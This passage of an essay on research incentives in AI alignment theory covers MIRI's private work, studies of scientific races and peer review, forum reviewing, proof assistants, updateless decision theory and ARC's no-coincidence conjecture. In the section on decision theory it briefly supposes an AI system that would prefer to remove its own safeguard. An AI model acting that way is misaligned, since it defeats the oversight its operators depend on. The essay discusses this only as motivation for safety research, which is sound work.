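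The policy did not bring the progress MIRI hoped for. The main private project aimed to find new foundations for AI, so that systems would be easier to align than those trained by gradient descent. In December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", because neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope to keep working mainly on it. Soares could not say whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI said that some staff were leaving and that most of its other research was also still private by default.

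It would be unfair to blame the failure on secrecy, because the project was very ambitious and most such projects fail even when the work is public. But the lack of outside readers may have made it harder to find out what went wrong, since an outside expert might have recognised a flaw in the theory. The 2018 update had listed less feedback from other researchers among the policy's drawbacks. The project is an imperfect example of alignment theory, because MIRI later described its main work between 2017 and 2020 as "engineering-heavy", and much of it involved writing software to test theoretical ideas.

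The announcement described the project's purpose but gave no technical account of what the researchers had tried. Fear of helping AI developers may still have been one reason. Another may be that nobody had much to gain by spending months writing up an approach that had not worked. Academics have the same problem, since journals seldom reward them for reporting failures.

### What funders rewarded

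If funders renewed grants mainly for published results, nonprofit theorists would have a financial reason to write papers, much as professors do. MIRI's income suggests that some funders did not insist on publication. In 2020, while most of its research was private, MIRI received about $6.4 million, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. The update that reported the failure of its main project also announced a $563,000 award from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser, partly because it had already received so much support. MIRI (2024) reported that it had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019.

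The funders may have seen private work, valued what MIRI did publish, or trusted the people involved for their past work, any of which would be a reasonable basis for a grant. Funding people rather than individual results also relieves the pressure to choose only problems that can be solved quickly, which was one of the complaints about academic credit. But it gives a theorist who already has the funder's trust little reason to write for anyone else.

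A young theorist without MIRI's reputation could not expect the same treatment, and publishing may not be enough to attract funding either. Kosoy's group publishes theorems, but its Manifund appeal failed, although it had other funders. The two organisations differ in so many ways that comparing them is weak evidence of how funders generally weigh publications. But MIRI, a well-known group, did raise millions of dollars in a year when most of its research was private.

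## Is the work checked less well?

A result that a theorist publishes may be wrong. If the case for academic credit is right, mistakes in alignment theory should survive longer than mistakes in comparable university work. Nobody can count the errors that every reader has missed, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it concerns how much care authors take before they publish, and the priority rule seems to make them less careful.

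### Why scientists in a race stop early

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked whether competition makes scientific work worse, using the same archive of protein structures they had used to measure the penalty for being scooped. In their model, a scientist with an idea decides how much to invest in starting the project, then how long to work on it before publishing. Each extra month of work improves the result by less than the one before and gives an unseen rival more time to publish first.

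Let *Q*(*m*) be the quality of the result after *m* years of work, as a share of the best quality possible. Let *r* be the yearly rate at which the scientist discounts a delayed reward, *p* the chance that a rival has started the same project, and *s* the share of the winner's credit that a loser receives. Let *d* be the longest head start, in years, that either of them could have. The scientist should stop working and publish when

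*Q*′(*m*)/*Q*(*m*) = *r* + *p*(1 − *s*) / [*d*(2 − *p*(1 − *s*))].

The left side is the percentage rate at which more work still improves the result. The right side is the disadvantage of waiting, which consists of ordinary impatience and the risk of losing the race.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project reaches 63 per cent of its possible quality after one year, 86 per cent after two and 95 per cent after three. The discount rate is 5 per cent and the longest head start is a year. With no rival, the scientist works for three years. Now suppose there is an even chance of a rival, and a loser gets 79 per cent of the winner's credit, roughly what Hill and Stein measured. The scientist then publishes after two years and four months, at 90 per cent of the possible quality. The biologists in Hill and Stein's survey expected a loser to get only 41 per cent. A scientist who believed that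 would publish after a year and eight months, at 82 per cent. So some of the lost quality may come from scientists overestimating the penalty for being scooped.

Important projects attract more investment and therefore more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will do their worst work on the questions most important to their field.

### Proteins that many teams wanted

To test this, Hill and Stein needed to measure a protein's importance separately from how well anyone had worked out its structure. They predicted how highly cited each paper would be from facts known before anyone had solved the structure, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about the protein. This prediction, which they called the protein's potential, explained about 18 per cent of the variation in the papers' citation ranks.

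They combined three measures of quality. The first is resolution, which works much as it does in a photograph. The second is how well the proposed structure fits the tenth of the data that the team sets aside for this test. The third is the share of angles in the protein's backbone that look physically implausible. The archive calculates or validates all three itself, so a team cannot improve its scores by misreporting them.

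The sample contained 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th, leaving out a group of publicly funded teams that they analysed separately. The high-potential proteins were about 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams working on them took about two and a half months less to get from collecting the data to depositing the structure, which typically takes 1.8 years. The structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the gap between an average structure and one at the 25th percentile. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that the results of such projects were "a little sketchier than we might want".

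Important proteins may be harder to work out, which could explain some of the loss of quality. Large proteins are harder, but allowing for size reduced the estimated loss by only about a tenth. Careless scientists choosing famous proteins can't be the whole explanation either, because when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the high-potential ones were still about half a standard deviation worse. The difference in speed was smaller in that comparison and might have been chance.

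They also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a promising project, and told some that a rival was probably working on it and others that there was probably no rival. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those without, and their score for planned checks was about 3 per cent lower. Scientists in most of the other fields they surveyed gave similar answers, but none of those fields was mathematics or computer science. The effect on checking is small, and it is based on what people said they would do.

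### Teams that cared less about being first

About a fifth of the structures in the sample came from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to work out the structures of a wide variety of proteins to make the rest easier for other scientists. These groups published papers on 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories, so they presumably cared less about being first.

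For low-potential proteins, the structural-genomics groups and the ordinary laboratories did work of about the same quality. Quality fell in both as a protein's potential rose, but between low- and high-potential proteins it fell about 0.4 standard deviations more in the ordinary laboratories. The structural-genomics groups also spent longer on high-potential proteins than on low-potential ones, while the ordinary laboratories spent less. Hill and Stein prefer 0.4 over 0.7 as an estimate of the effect of competition, because any hidden difficulty of high-potential proteins should affect both kinds of team. They consider 0.4 conservative, since the structural-genomics groups may have raced a little too.

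These groups look much like an alignment nonprofit. They had a mission, lived on grants, and released most of their results without writing a paper. On average, they deposited a structure about seven months after collecting the data, while other laboratories took about 20 months. Defenders of forums could cite them as evidence that researchers can work quickly and carefully without much academic credit. Critics of forums could reply that four out of five of the structures never got a paper to explain them, and that Krueger criticized AI safety researchers for the same fault.

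The comparison may not carry over to alignment theory, mainly because the archive gave every structure an objective score. Anyone, including the funder, could see a careless team's poor resolution. No such score exists for a proof about idealised agents, let alone for a conceptual argument, and Hill and Stein find it hard to imagine an objective ranking of mathematics papers by quality. Removing the race may just let people relax if nobody can see whether their work is careful.

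Funding was different too. The American part of the structural-genomics effort lasted 15 years and cost nearly $1 billion, and its funders could count what they were paying for. A group like CORAL, with several small funders, has more reason to hurry. Alignment theorists may also hurry because they think AI will soon become dangerous, a belief that raises the discount rate in the model. In the example above, a theorist with no rivals and a discount rate of 30 per cent would stop after about a year and a half, at 77 per cent of the possible quality. That is worse than the result for the biologist with an exaggerated fear of being scooped. Stopping then may still be the right decision if time is short, but it means that leaving academia does not necessarily give people time to check their work.

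Academic theorists may not race as much as biologists. Hill and Stein say a field needs three things to show the same pattern. Its researchers must agree on which projects are important, they must be worse off for losing a race, and quality must come from steady effort rather than lucky breakthroughs. Alignment theorists disagree about which problems matter, and most of them would escape few rivals by leaving academia.

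The harm a rushed result does also depends on how hard it is to repair. In structural biology, later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to grow new crystals and start again. The first improvement took about three years on average, and Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total. Repairing theory can take much less work, because a reader who finds a gap in a proof can sometimes fill it and keep everything else. But somebody has to read the proof closely enough to find the gap, and a false lemma near the beginning can invalidate whatever depends on it.

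### Simulated scientists

In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) reached a similar conclusion with a computer simulation. Their simulated scientists chose how large a sample to collect for each study. Large samples made the findings more reliable but took longer, so a rival was more likely to publish first. Each new generation tended to copy the most successful scientists' strategies from the one before. When the rewards went mainly to whoever was first, the population moved towards small samples and less reliable studies. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) tested a related idea on people in a laboratory and found that participants gathered less information when they competed for novelty.

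In the simulation, science became more reliable when scientists who came second got more of the credit. Some journals already do this by agreeing to consider papers with findings that someone else has just published. Making each study more expensive to start also helped, because the cost fell hardest on scientists who ran many careless ones. Surprisingly, raising the reward for negative results made science less reliable, because small studies often find nothing and a scientist could collect the reward without doing a large one.

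The result about starting costs suggests a problem for forums, where publishing another post takes almost no effort and authors may already have too little reason to finish their work. The analogy is loose, since theorists do not collect samples. The result also comes from a simulation, which shows only what follows from its assumptions, and one of the paper's reviewers called the main results "a bit inevitable" for that reason.

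In *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, a retrospective on the project behind the paper, Tiokhin reports that no reviewer checked the simulation's code, although the whole paper depended on it. One reviewer apologised, citing "pressures of time". Tiokhin's team hired an outside party to check the code, which no journal had asked them to do. Long proofs probably tend to go unchecked too, because checking one line by line can take days.

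### How often two committees disagree

Even when reviewers read a paper, they may disagree about it. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested this in 2014 by giving 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 (26 per cent), and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

The right comparison is with committees that choose at random. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), NeurIPS typically accepts 23.5 per cent of papers. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would both accept 5.5 per cent of papers and both reject 58.5 per cent, so they would disagree on 36 per cent. The real committees disagreed only a little over a quarter less often than that.

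NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when the field was much larger. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on about 23 per cent of papers, so the growth of the field had not made the decisions noticeably more arbitrary. Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers, and the figure fell to 16 per cent when near misses, such as a paper that one committee barely accepted and the other barely rejected, were counted as agreements. But the committees did not do well at picking out the best work. One chose 29 of the papers for the top two categories and the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

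This fits Heesen and Bright's view that reviewers do not reliably sort good papers from bad. It also weakens one argument for academic venues, that outsiders can use acceptance to decide which alignment theorists to trust. Acceptance carries some information, but when one committee rejects a theorist's paper, another might well have accepted it.

The NeurIPS experiments are weaker evidence about whether reviewers find errors. Two committees can agree to reject a correct paper because they find it dull, or to accept a paper with a mistake that neither noticed. Reviewers also often disagree about how interesting a paper is, and those who disagree about the decision may each have sent the author useful corrections. A fair comparison of forums with journals would require planting known errors in some proofs and seeing who found them, which these experiments did not do.

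### Reviewing alignment posts on LessWrong

Alignment researchers have tried several times to add reviews to the forums. In 2021 Shimi, Collman and Perret, in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, reviewed a number of posts to find out what peer review for the field might look like. A larger attempt used the LessWrong Review, in which the site's users review old posts and vote on which have lasting value. *Review AI Alignment posts*, the early 2023 appeal described above, asked researchers to use the LessWrong Review for alignment work from 2021.

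Users had nominated 88 alignment posts for the Review, and ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge was among those with the most votes. The appeal was for in-depth reviews of the top ten, because people would probably read them for years and might base new research on them. That is a good reason to check a post, but the Review therefore directs most of the attention to work that is already popular. Users would be unlikely to nominate an obscure, flawed proof.

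Rohin Shah, who had expected the reviewers to repeat old disagreements, also doubted that they could fix the work's flaws. Shah thought much alignment work was confused or stated its points without arguing for them, and that reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors. Another commenter replied that reviewers only needed to make different mistakes from the authors. Shah agreed, but still did not expect them to catch much.

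Suppose an author removes 80 of the 100 errors in a draft. A reviewer who is no more skilful than the author but thinks differently might catch 16 of the remaining 20. A reviewer from the same small circle, who tends to overlook the same things as the author, might catch only 5. Alignment theorists who ask only close colleagues for comments may therefore get less checking than the number of comments suggests. Academic reviewers are more likely to think differently, but they may know too little about the subject to find the errors.

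Another suggestion was to split each review into a section on whether the work was worth doing and a section on its details. The person who suggested it thought that LessWrong discussions had plenty about whether work was worth doing but not much about the details. Shah said that academic reviewers concentrate on the details, and that this helps because someone who has gone through the evidence can point out where it is stronger or weaker than it looks, whereas readers have usually heard the big-picture arguments before.

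Some academic venues record judgments of a paper's soundness and interest separately, while a forum's karma combines them in a single score. Reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, give each paper a score for soundness. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used such scores to label 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions.

Timing is also a problem. One participant guessed that detailed reviews are most useful soon after a work appears, while a review two years later is better for judging its importance. Sometimes colleagues go through the details in a private document before the author posts anything. That review may be thorough, but a stranger can't tell whether it happened.

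Opinions about the whole system varied. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, one commenter called LessWrong "quite bad" for safety research and probably worse than academic publishing overall. This person wanted ratings from structured reviews, rather than readers' votes, to decide how prominent a post was. Someone responsible for the Alignment Forum admitted neglecting its design for quite a while. Another commenter proposed a journal that would pay for careful reviews. None of them compared how many mistakes the two systems catch.

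Reviewers on the Alignment Forum sometimes challenge a post's central claim. In the forum's list of reviews, *Reviews (All Years)*, one reviewer disputes how an author understood the Solomonoff prior, a way of giving simpler hypotheses a higher starting probability. Another thinks a post's main thesis is wrong, and has seen many people "make confident wrong inferences on the basis of it". If the second reviewer is right, the forum caught an error, but only after many people had relied on it. Both reviews dispute what a post assumes or concludes, which is easier to challenge from general knowledge than a false step in a proof.

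Cases like these cannot settle how well forums check theory, because an error leaves no public trace if a colleague finds it in a private draft or if nobody finds it at all. Still, the people who knew the forum best were asking for more detailed criticism than they were getting, which suggests that work there was not checked closely enough.

### Whether experts can recognise good research

Reviewers are supposed to judge whether work is worth pursuing as well as whether it is correct, and in AI safety even experienced people often disagree about what is worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to compare research proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The final test kept only the judgments they said they held strongly, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

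Even after the discussions and the filtering, Baig and colleagues estimated that a human expert would agree with the preferred answer only 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Both steps should have raised agreement, so experts would presumably agree less about an ordinary batch of proposals, and might agree even less without time to discuss them. One commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had been given enough resources to form a considered opinion.

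Of the AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts most often, on 60 per cent of the pairs. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would often score between 40 and 60 per cent, so this is weak evidence that the model did better than chance. It is no evidence that an AI system could yet replace an expert in deciding which safety research deserves attention.

Baig and colleagues used proposals for experiments, not finished theory. Agreement about theory might well be lower, since theorists disagree about which questions matter and have no experimental results to appeal to. But a finished paper contains more to judge than a proposal. Neither a forum nor a journal can make experts agree when they have different ideas of what would help, although a journal's editor can choose reviewers from more than one side.

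A study of management research suggests that institutions' decisions may contain information about quality that individuals find hard to express. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked eleven leading AI models to sort research pitches into four tiers of quality. The models were right 31 per cent of the time on average, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Models that Gong and colleagues trained on journals' past decisions about what to publish did better than both models without this training and human experts.

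If journal decisions were mostly noise, those models would have had little to learn. Individual decisions can be erratic, as at NeurIPS, but thousands of them together still follow a pattern. The pattern may partly reflect fashion, though, and a model that learns what journals accept will learn their prejudices along with their standards. Alignment theory has no comparable record of decisions. A model could learn to predict its years of karma scores, but it would be learning what forum readers enjoy.

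### What a proof checker can settle

In the mathematical part of alignment theory, a computer can do some of the checking that authors and reviewers neglect. To use a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, an author must write the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language. The program then tests whether every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Readers no longer have to rely on the author, a reviewer or the votes of people who may not have read the whole proof.

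In Kosoy and Pathak's work on bandits, for example, a proof assistant could confirm that the algorithm's regret grows no faster than they state, given their definitions of the game, the learner and the adversary. Someone who understands both those definitions and the problem they are meant to capture would still have to judge whether a game of that kind is a good model of an AI system acting in the real world.

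A theorem can also be correct but apply to nothing. Suppose a theorist lists five properties that a safe agent should have, and proves that any agent with all five will let its operators switch it off. If no agent can have all five at once, the theorem is still true, because there is no counterexample, and a proof assistant will accept it. A human reviewer might find the problem in an afternoon by asking for an example of such an agent. If the proof is machine-checked, the reviewer has more time for such questions, because only the definitions and the statement of the theorem need careful reading.

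Proof assistants don't help with work that contains no proof. In its report on eliciting latent knowledge, ARC posed a problem and argued about possible solutions, and much of the report's value depended on whether the problem was the right one. A proof assistant can't check that kind of argument, or the choice of infra-Bayesianism over some other theory of agents.

Writing a formal proof by hand was so slow that few theorists would have bothered. That is changing because AI systems now match or exceed people on many tasks whose answers can be verified, as Gong and colleagues note. If forums and journals both expected formal proofs, false lemmas would be a much smaller part of their dispute. The requirement would also discourage authors from posting a string of careless results, a little like the starting costs in Tiokhin's simulation, but this effect would weaken as formal proofs become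 easier to write. A theorist with a good AI system might produce a dozen correct theorems in a month, and other people would still have to work out which ones were relevant to making AI safe.

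## Do later results build on earlier ones?

A researcher who wants to build on a stranger's theorem has to find it, decide whether to trust it and understand it well enough to extend it. They should also cite it, so that later readers can trace the idea back. If the case for academic credit is right, we would expect alignment theorists to build on one another's results less than theorists in academic fields of similar size do.

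### What happened when cells moved to a public library

Biologists have a similar problem, because extending someone's experiment often requires the same living cells. They can ask the original laboratory for a sample or order one from a biological resource centre, which stores cells and microorganisms, checks their identity and supplies them to anyone. The checks matter because cells get mixed up. In the 1970s, Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators found that a vigorous cell line called HeLa had contaminated dozens of others then in wide use, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research.

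Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, asked whether scientists build more on a paper once such a centre holds the cells it describes. The most useful cells are the most likely to end up in a centre, so comparing papers with and without deposited cells would be misleading. Furman and Stern therefore studied three collections that moved to the American Type Culture Collection, the largest centre, for reasons unrelated to how much scientists used the cells. Two moved in the early 1980s because of funding problems at the Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering, and the third began moving in 1994, when the scientist who kept it changed jobs.

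The cells in these collections came from 108 papers. Furman and Stern paired each paper with a similar one from the same journal, then compared how citations to each changed after the cells moved. The papers whose cells moved were already cited more, and Furman and Stern reported in a 2010 manuscript that their citations rose by a further 57 to 135 per cent after the move, depending on the method. The increase grew from about 40 per cent at first to more than 125 per cent after ten years. Related papers by the same authors also gained citations, so scientists were probably not just switching from one paper to another.

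Other scientists could already get these cells before the move. After it, someone checked them, preserved them and supplied them to everybody on the same terms. Forum posts are like the cells before the move because they are public but nobody certifies them. Stern told MIT News that producing a piece of knowledge "doesn't necessarily mean that it can be used by others".

The scientists who wrote the papers got no new reward for writing them, and most had published years earlier. So the study supports the complaint that forums lack checking and curation more directly than the complaint that they lack academic credit. Furman and Stern consider such checking a public good, much like peer review.

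The comparison with theory is imperfect because anyone can copy a proof for free, whereas cells are expensive to keep alive. The study also cannot separate the effect of the checks from the effect of easier access. However, there is weak statistical evidence that the gain was somewhat larger for papers outside the leading journals. We would expect this if the checks mattered, because readers had less reason to trust those papers.

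### Updateless decision theory, 2009 to 2025

Wei Dai posted updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong in 2009, in response to Yudkowsky's early writing on decision theory. Under UDT, an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates UDT with a coin toss. A being that can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $10, and under the two most popular decision theories you should refuse. But before the toss, being the sort of person who pays was worth half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45 on average. An agent that follows UDT therefore pays.

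Dai improved the theory within a year. Under the first version, an agent chooses each action separately, which can go wrong when it has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, has its memory erased, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. Under the first version, the agent presses red if it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that it will press red on the other occasion. Under Dai's 2010 version, it chooses a whole plan at once and so presses green both times.

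The theory was also supposed to be reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent using it would not want to replace its own way of making decisions. This matters for safety because a safeguard is of little use if the AI system would prefer to remove it. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem for agents that act only on what they can prove, and found an obstacle in Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Stuart Armstrong pointed out the same year that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But as far as Demski and colleagues know, nobody published a proof that UDT was reflectively consistent until they did in March 2025.

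Their first proof takes only a few lines. For any plan *π* in which the agent rewrites itself, there is a plan eff(*π*) that looks the same from the outside but involves no rewriting. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, in the sense that an agent's expected reward depends only on its outward behaviour. Then

E[*u* | *π*] = E[*u* | eff(*π*)],

where *u* is the agent's utility. The two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because otherwise the world could simply punish agents that left themselves alone.

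Demski and colleagues did not find this result very satisfying, because the agent works out its whole plan in a single calculation and never has to trust a later version of itself whose choices it cannot foresee. They also proved a result for Dai's first version, which makes its choices one at a time. But they had to assume that the agent would never get stuck in a coordination problem like the one with the buttons, and they called this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

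Demski published a follow-up in the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. It considers an agent that can send advice to itself at other moments instead of rewriting itself. In the decision problems that Demski counts as fair, an agent that expects to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The follow-up also gives conditions under which this expectation will be correct, although its theorems still need strong assumptions. It borrows ideas from Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, who first published much of their work on those ideas on the forums. Another piece, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, weakens one of the assumptions in *Understanding Trust* so that it only has to hold on average as the agent learns.

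Forum authors built on Dai's idea quickly in its first few years, and theorists built on it again after the 2025 proofs, with a gap in between. In 2018, Nate Soares announced a solution to the original version of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's problem. It might have helped to fill the gap, but he hadn't written the paper, so other theorists couldn't use his solution.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

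A much quicker sequence began with a conjecture by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, we would expect someone to be able to explain why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, posted in early 2025, turned this suggestion into a precise statement about circuits.

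The circuits turn a string of 3*n* bits into another of the same length, and are reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and if the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing an output ending in *n* zeros. When *n* is 5, there are 1,024 inputs with a 1 in 32 chance each, so we would expect 32 of them to produce such an output. The chance that none did would be roughly one in a hundred trillion.

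Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason, such as one that flips every bit. ARC conjectured that there is always a reason, and that it is always fairly short. More exactly, it conjectured that some fast program can check a proposed explanation against a circuit. For every circuit with the property, the program accepts at least one explanation of reasonable length, while for 99 per cent of random circuits it accepts none. If the figure were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, an unresolved claim that most computer scientists expect to be false.

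ARC's hope of finding mechanistic explanations for trained neural networks is based on the same intuition. ARC said it would like to know if the conjecture was false, since it might then change its research direction. It also described earlier versions of the conjecture that failed, including one that a program could satisfy just by running the circuit on a few random inputs.

Other people soon built on the conjecture. On 7 March 2025, the forum post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* showed that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. In October, Dunbar and Aaronson's *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) extended it from circuits to neural networks, the systems ARC wants to explain.

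For a coincidence to be surprising in a network, a random network must behave much like a random function. Dunbar and Aaronson worked out that whether very wide networks with random weights do so depends on their activation function, the operation each artificial neuron applies to its input. If this function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs, the network's outputs for two different inputs become nearly independent as layers are added. The common activation function tanh meets this condition, and so does ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, once about 0.4 is subtracted from its output. Dunbar and Aaronson then proposed a new coincidence for such networks, in which no input in a given set produces an output made up entirely of negative numbers.

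This sequence was a little slower than it looks. According to the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC had formulated the conjecture in 2023 and had not worked on it directly for a while. Outsiders first saw it about two years after it was formulated, and responded within months.

### Why one idea moved faster than the other

The place of publication probably doesn't explain much of the difference. Both ideas first reached the public through online posts, and Demski's follow-up and Dunbar and Aaronson's paper were both accepted for the ODYSSEY proceedings. But ARC's post had a better-prepared audience. The post included a section on why theoretical computer scientists should find the conjecture interesting, and Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had a grant from Open Philanthropy to apply complexity theory to alignment. Far fewer theorists could have made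 a living from such work in 2009.

Precision seems to have helped more. Each version of UDT fits into one line of mathematics, but people hadn't stated exactly what theorem they wanted, including what counts as a fair world and which kinds of self-modification to allow. Once Demski and colleagues had written down their assumptions one by one, other work could weaken one of them. ARC gave outsiders similarly exact statements to work on from the start.

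The experience of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also suggests that precision helps. In *Competing with sampling*, an ARC researcher wrote that in 2025 the organisation was making theoretical progress faster than at any time since 2022, when the researcher first worked there. The researcher credited most of this to a more specific goal, predicting a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. A later ARC post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, says that this goal produced many concrete problems and that progress on them clarified the larger questions. These are ARC's judgments of its own work, and the organisation may have sped up for other reasons too.

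The difficulty of the proof probably doesn't explain a delay of more than fifteen years, because the first proof is a few lines long. Finding the right definitions may have been much harder, and Demski and colleagues still don't have the theorem they would like. The results that followed one another quickly were easier steps. Dunbar and Aaronson did not try to prove ARC's conjecture but carried it over to a new setting, using what one reviewer called a fairly straightforward extension of known results. Nobody seems to have taken the harder step of proving or refuting the conjecture, and ARC suspects that, if true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

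Theorists also disagree about whether UDT is right, so fewer people want to extend it. In *Coherent Care*, Demski described having many ideas for the next theorem and trouble narrowing them down, while thinking of particular friends who were still unconvinced by the theory. Some critics think UDT addresses a different question from other decision theories, since it is about choosing the best plan and they are about choosing the best action.

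Weak credit may also have contributed to the delay. Forum readers already had an informal reason to believe that an agent following UDT would not want to rewrite itself, so they would have learned little from a short proof. A university researcher might have been able to publish a paper for proving it first. This is only a guess, because nobody has explained why the proof took so long. Two cases are also too few to show how often short but useful proofs go unwritten.

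### Finding work on the forums, and rediscovering it

No one seems to have published a count of how often papers cite forum posts, or of how often academics rediscover the ideas in them. The closest thing is a 2022 map of the field, *Researching Alignment Research*, by Kirchner and colleagues. They collected alignment writing from forums, preprints and other sources, and found a fast-growing field with several subfields that communicated in different ways. They thought that researchers' habit of sharing ideas quickly across many media had made the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter. This supports the worry that outsiders can't find earlier work, but a map of topics does not show whether later results use earlier ones.

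UDT may be an example of rediscovery. In 2010 the philosopher Christopher Meacham published a similar proposal called cohesive decision theory. Many years later, a participant in a forum discussion said it was basically the original UDT. Another replied that it doesn't treat an agent as an algorithm, as UDT does, and is closer to a simpler relative of UDT. If the first participant is right, philosophers and forum authors spent years separately developing much the same idea.

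Strangers do sometimes find the work and use it. As described earlier, university researchers put infra-Bayesianism into practice from forum posts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a long paper on how AI agents can learn about one another, relies on reflective oracles, which researchers at MIRI and elsewhere had developed by 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the device themselves. If a program is built to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random. The 2015 papers had already proved that such a device is logically possible, which is not obvious, so the 2025 paper could state the theorem and cite them.

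One of the paper's authors later said on a forum that the team had drawn heavily on Demski and Garrabrant too. But the team had not known about another 2025 paper, by Cole Wyeth and colleagues, that gave reflective oracles a firmer basis, because it had done most of its work before that paper appeared. Academic credit would not have prevented this, since both groups wrote papers, but earlier discussion might have.

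People also pass ideas on in person, which favours those who can attend the right events. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* is a forum essay by someone who describes being "a bit of an outsider" to UDT's development. It came out of conversations with Demski, Garrabrant and others at a conference at Carnegie Mellon. A mathematician who had only read the posts would have found it harder to tell which objections people had already answered.

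Even a careful citation count would miss some of the earlier work that researchers use. *Quantifying the impact of biobanks and cohort studies* (Dorantes Gilardi et al., 2025) examined articles connected with biobanks, which store human samples and medical data for research. On average, 41 per cent of the articles cited none of the papers that describe the biobank, even though biomedical researchers depend on citations for their careers. About 60 per cent had a member of the biobank as a co-author, so some of the people who went uncited were credited that way.

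### A credit dispute in mathematical physics

Academic mathematical physicists, who care about who was first, had a similar problem in 2026. OpenAI gave a committee of five outside experts an AI system's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The committee reported in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, but not whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. The theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak, so the committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

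The committee also found that the earlier work on which the proof rests "is not properly credited". This was OpenAI's second such dispute in three months. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* on a dispute over the company's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. OpenAI denied any ties to other research. An AI system that has read the alignment forums could likewise use a theorist's post without citing it.

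The Yang–Mills committee treated checking for fair attribution as part of its job, along with checking for correctness. Its decision to hold back OpenAI's material while it checked both was controversial. When it published its complaint about credit, it also released all the material it still held and called for physicists to agree on a policy. By contrast, an alignment theorist whose forum post goes uncited has to hope that a reader who knows both pieces of work will point out the omission.

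## The Alignment Journal as an attempt to supply the missing reward

The Alignment Journal pays people to notice omissions of that kind. Its reviewers look for mistakes in a paper and describe how it relates to earlier work. The author gets a publication that a university can recognise. The founders want to offer alignment theorists some of the rewards that academics get, without the slowness and conservatism they dislike in older journals.

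### From announcement to first submissions

The managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, announced the project in early 2026 and published detailed plans in April. They first invited selected authors to submit, then opened the journal to everyone on 22 October.

Eight senior editors decide what to publish. They include Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, as well as the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe and the philosopher Seth Lazar. According to the Alignment Journal, a senior editor usually recruits another researcher, called an action editor, to run a paper's review. The seven advisers do not normally handle papers, but one who agrees to act as ombudsman can hear complaints against the editors.

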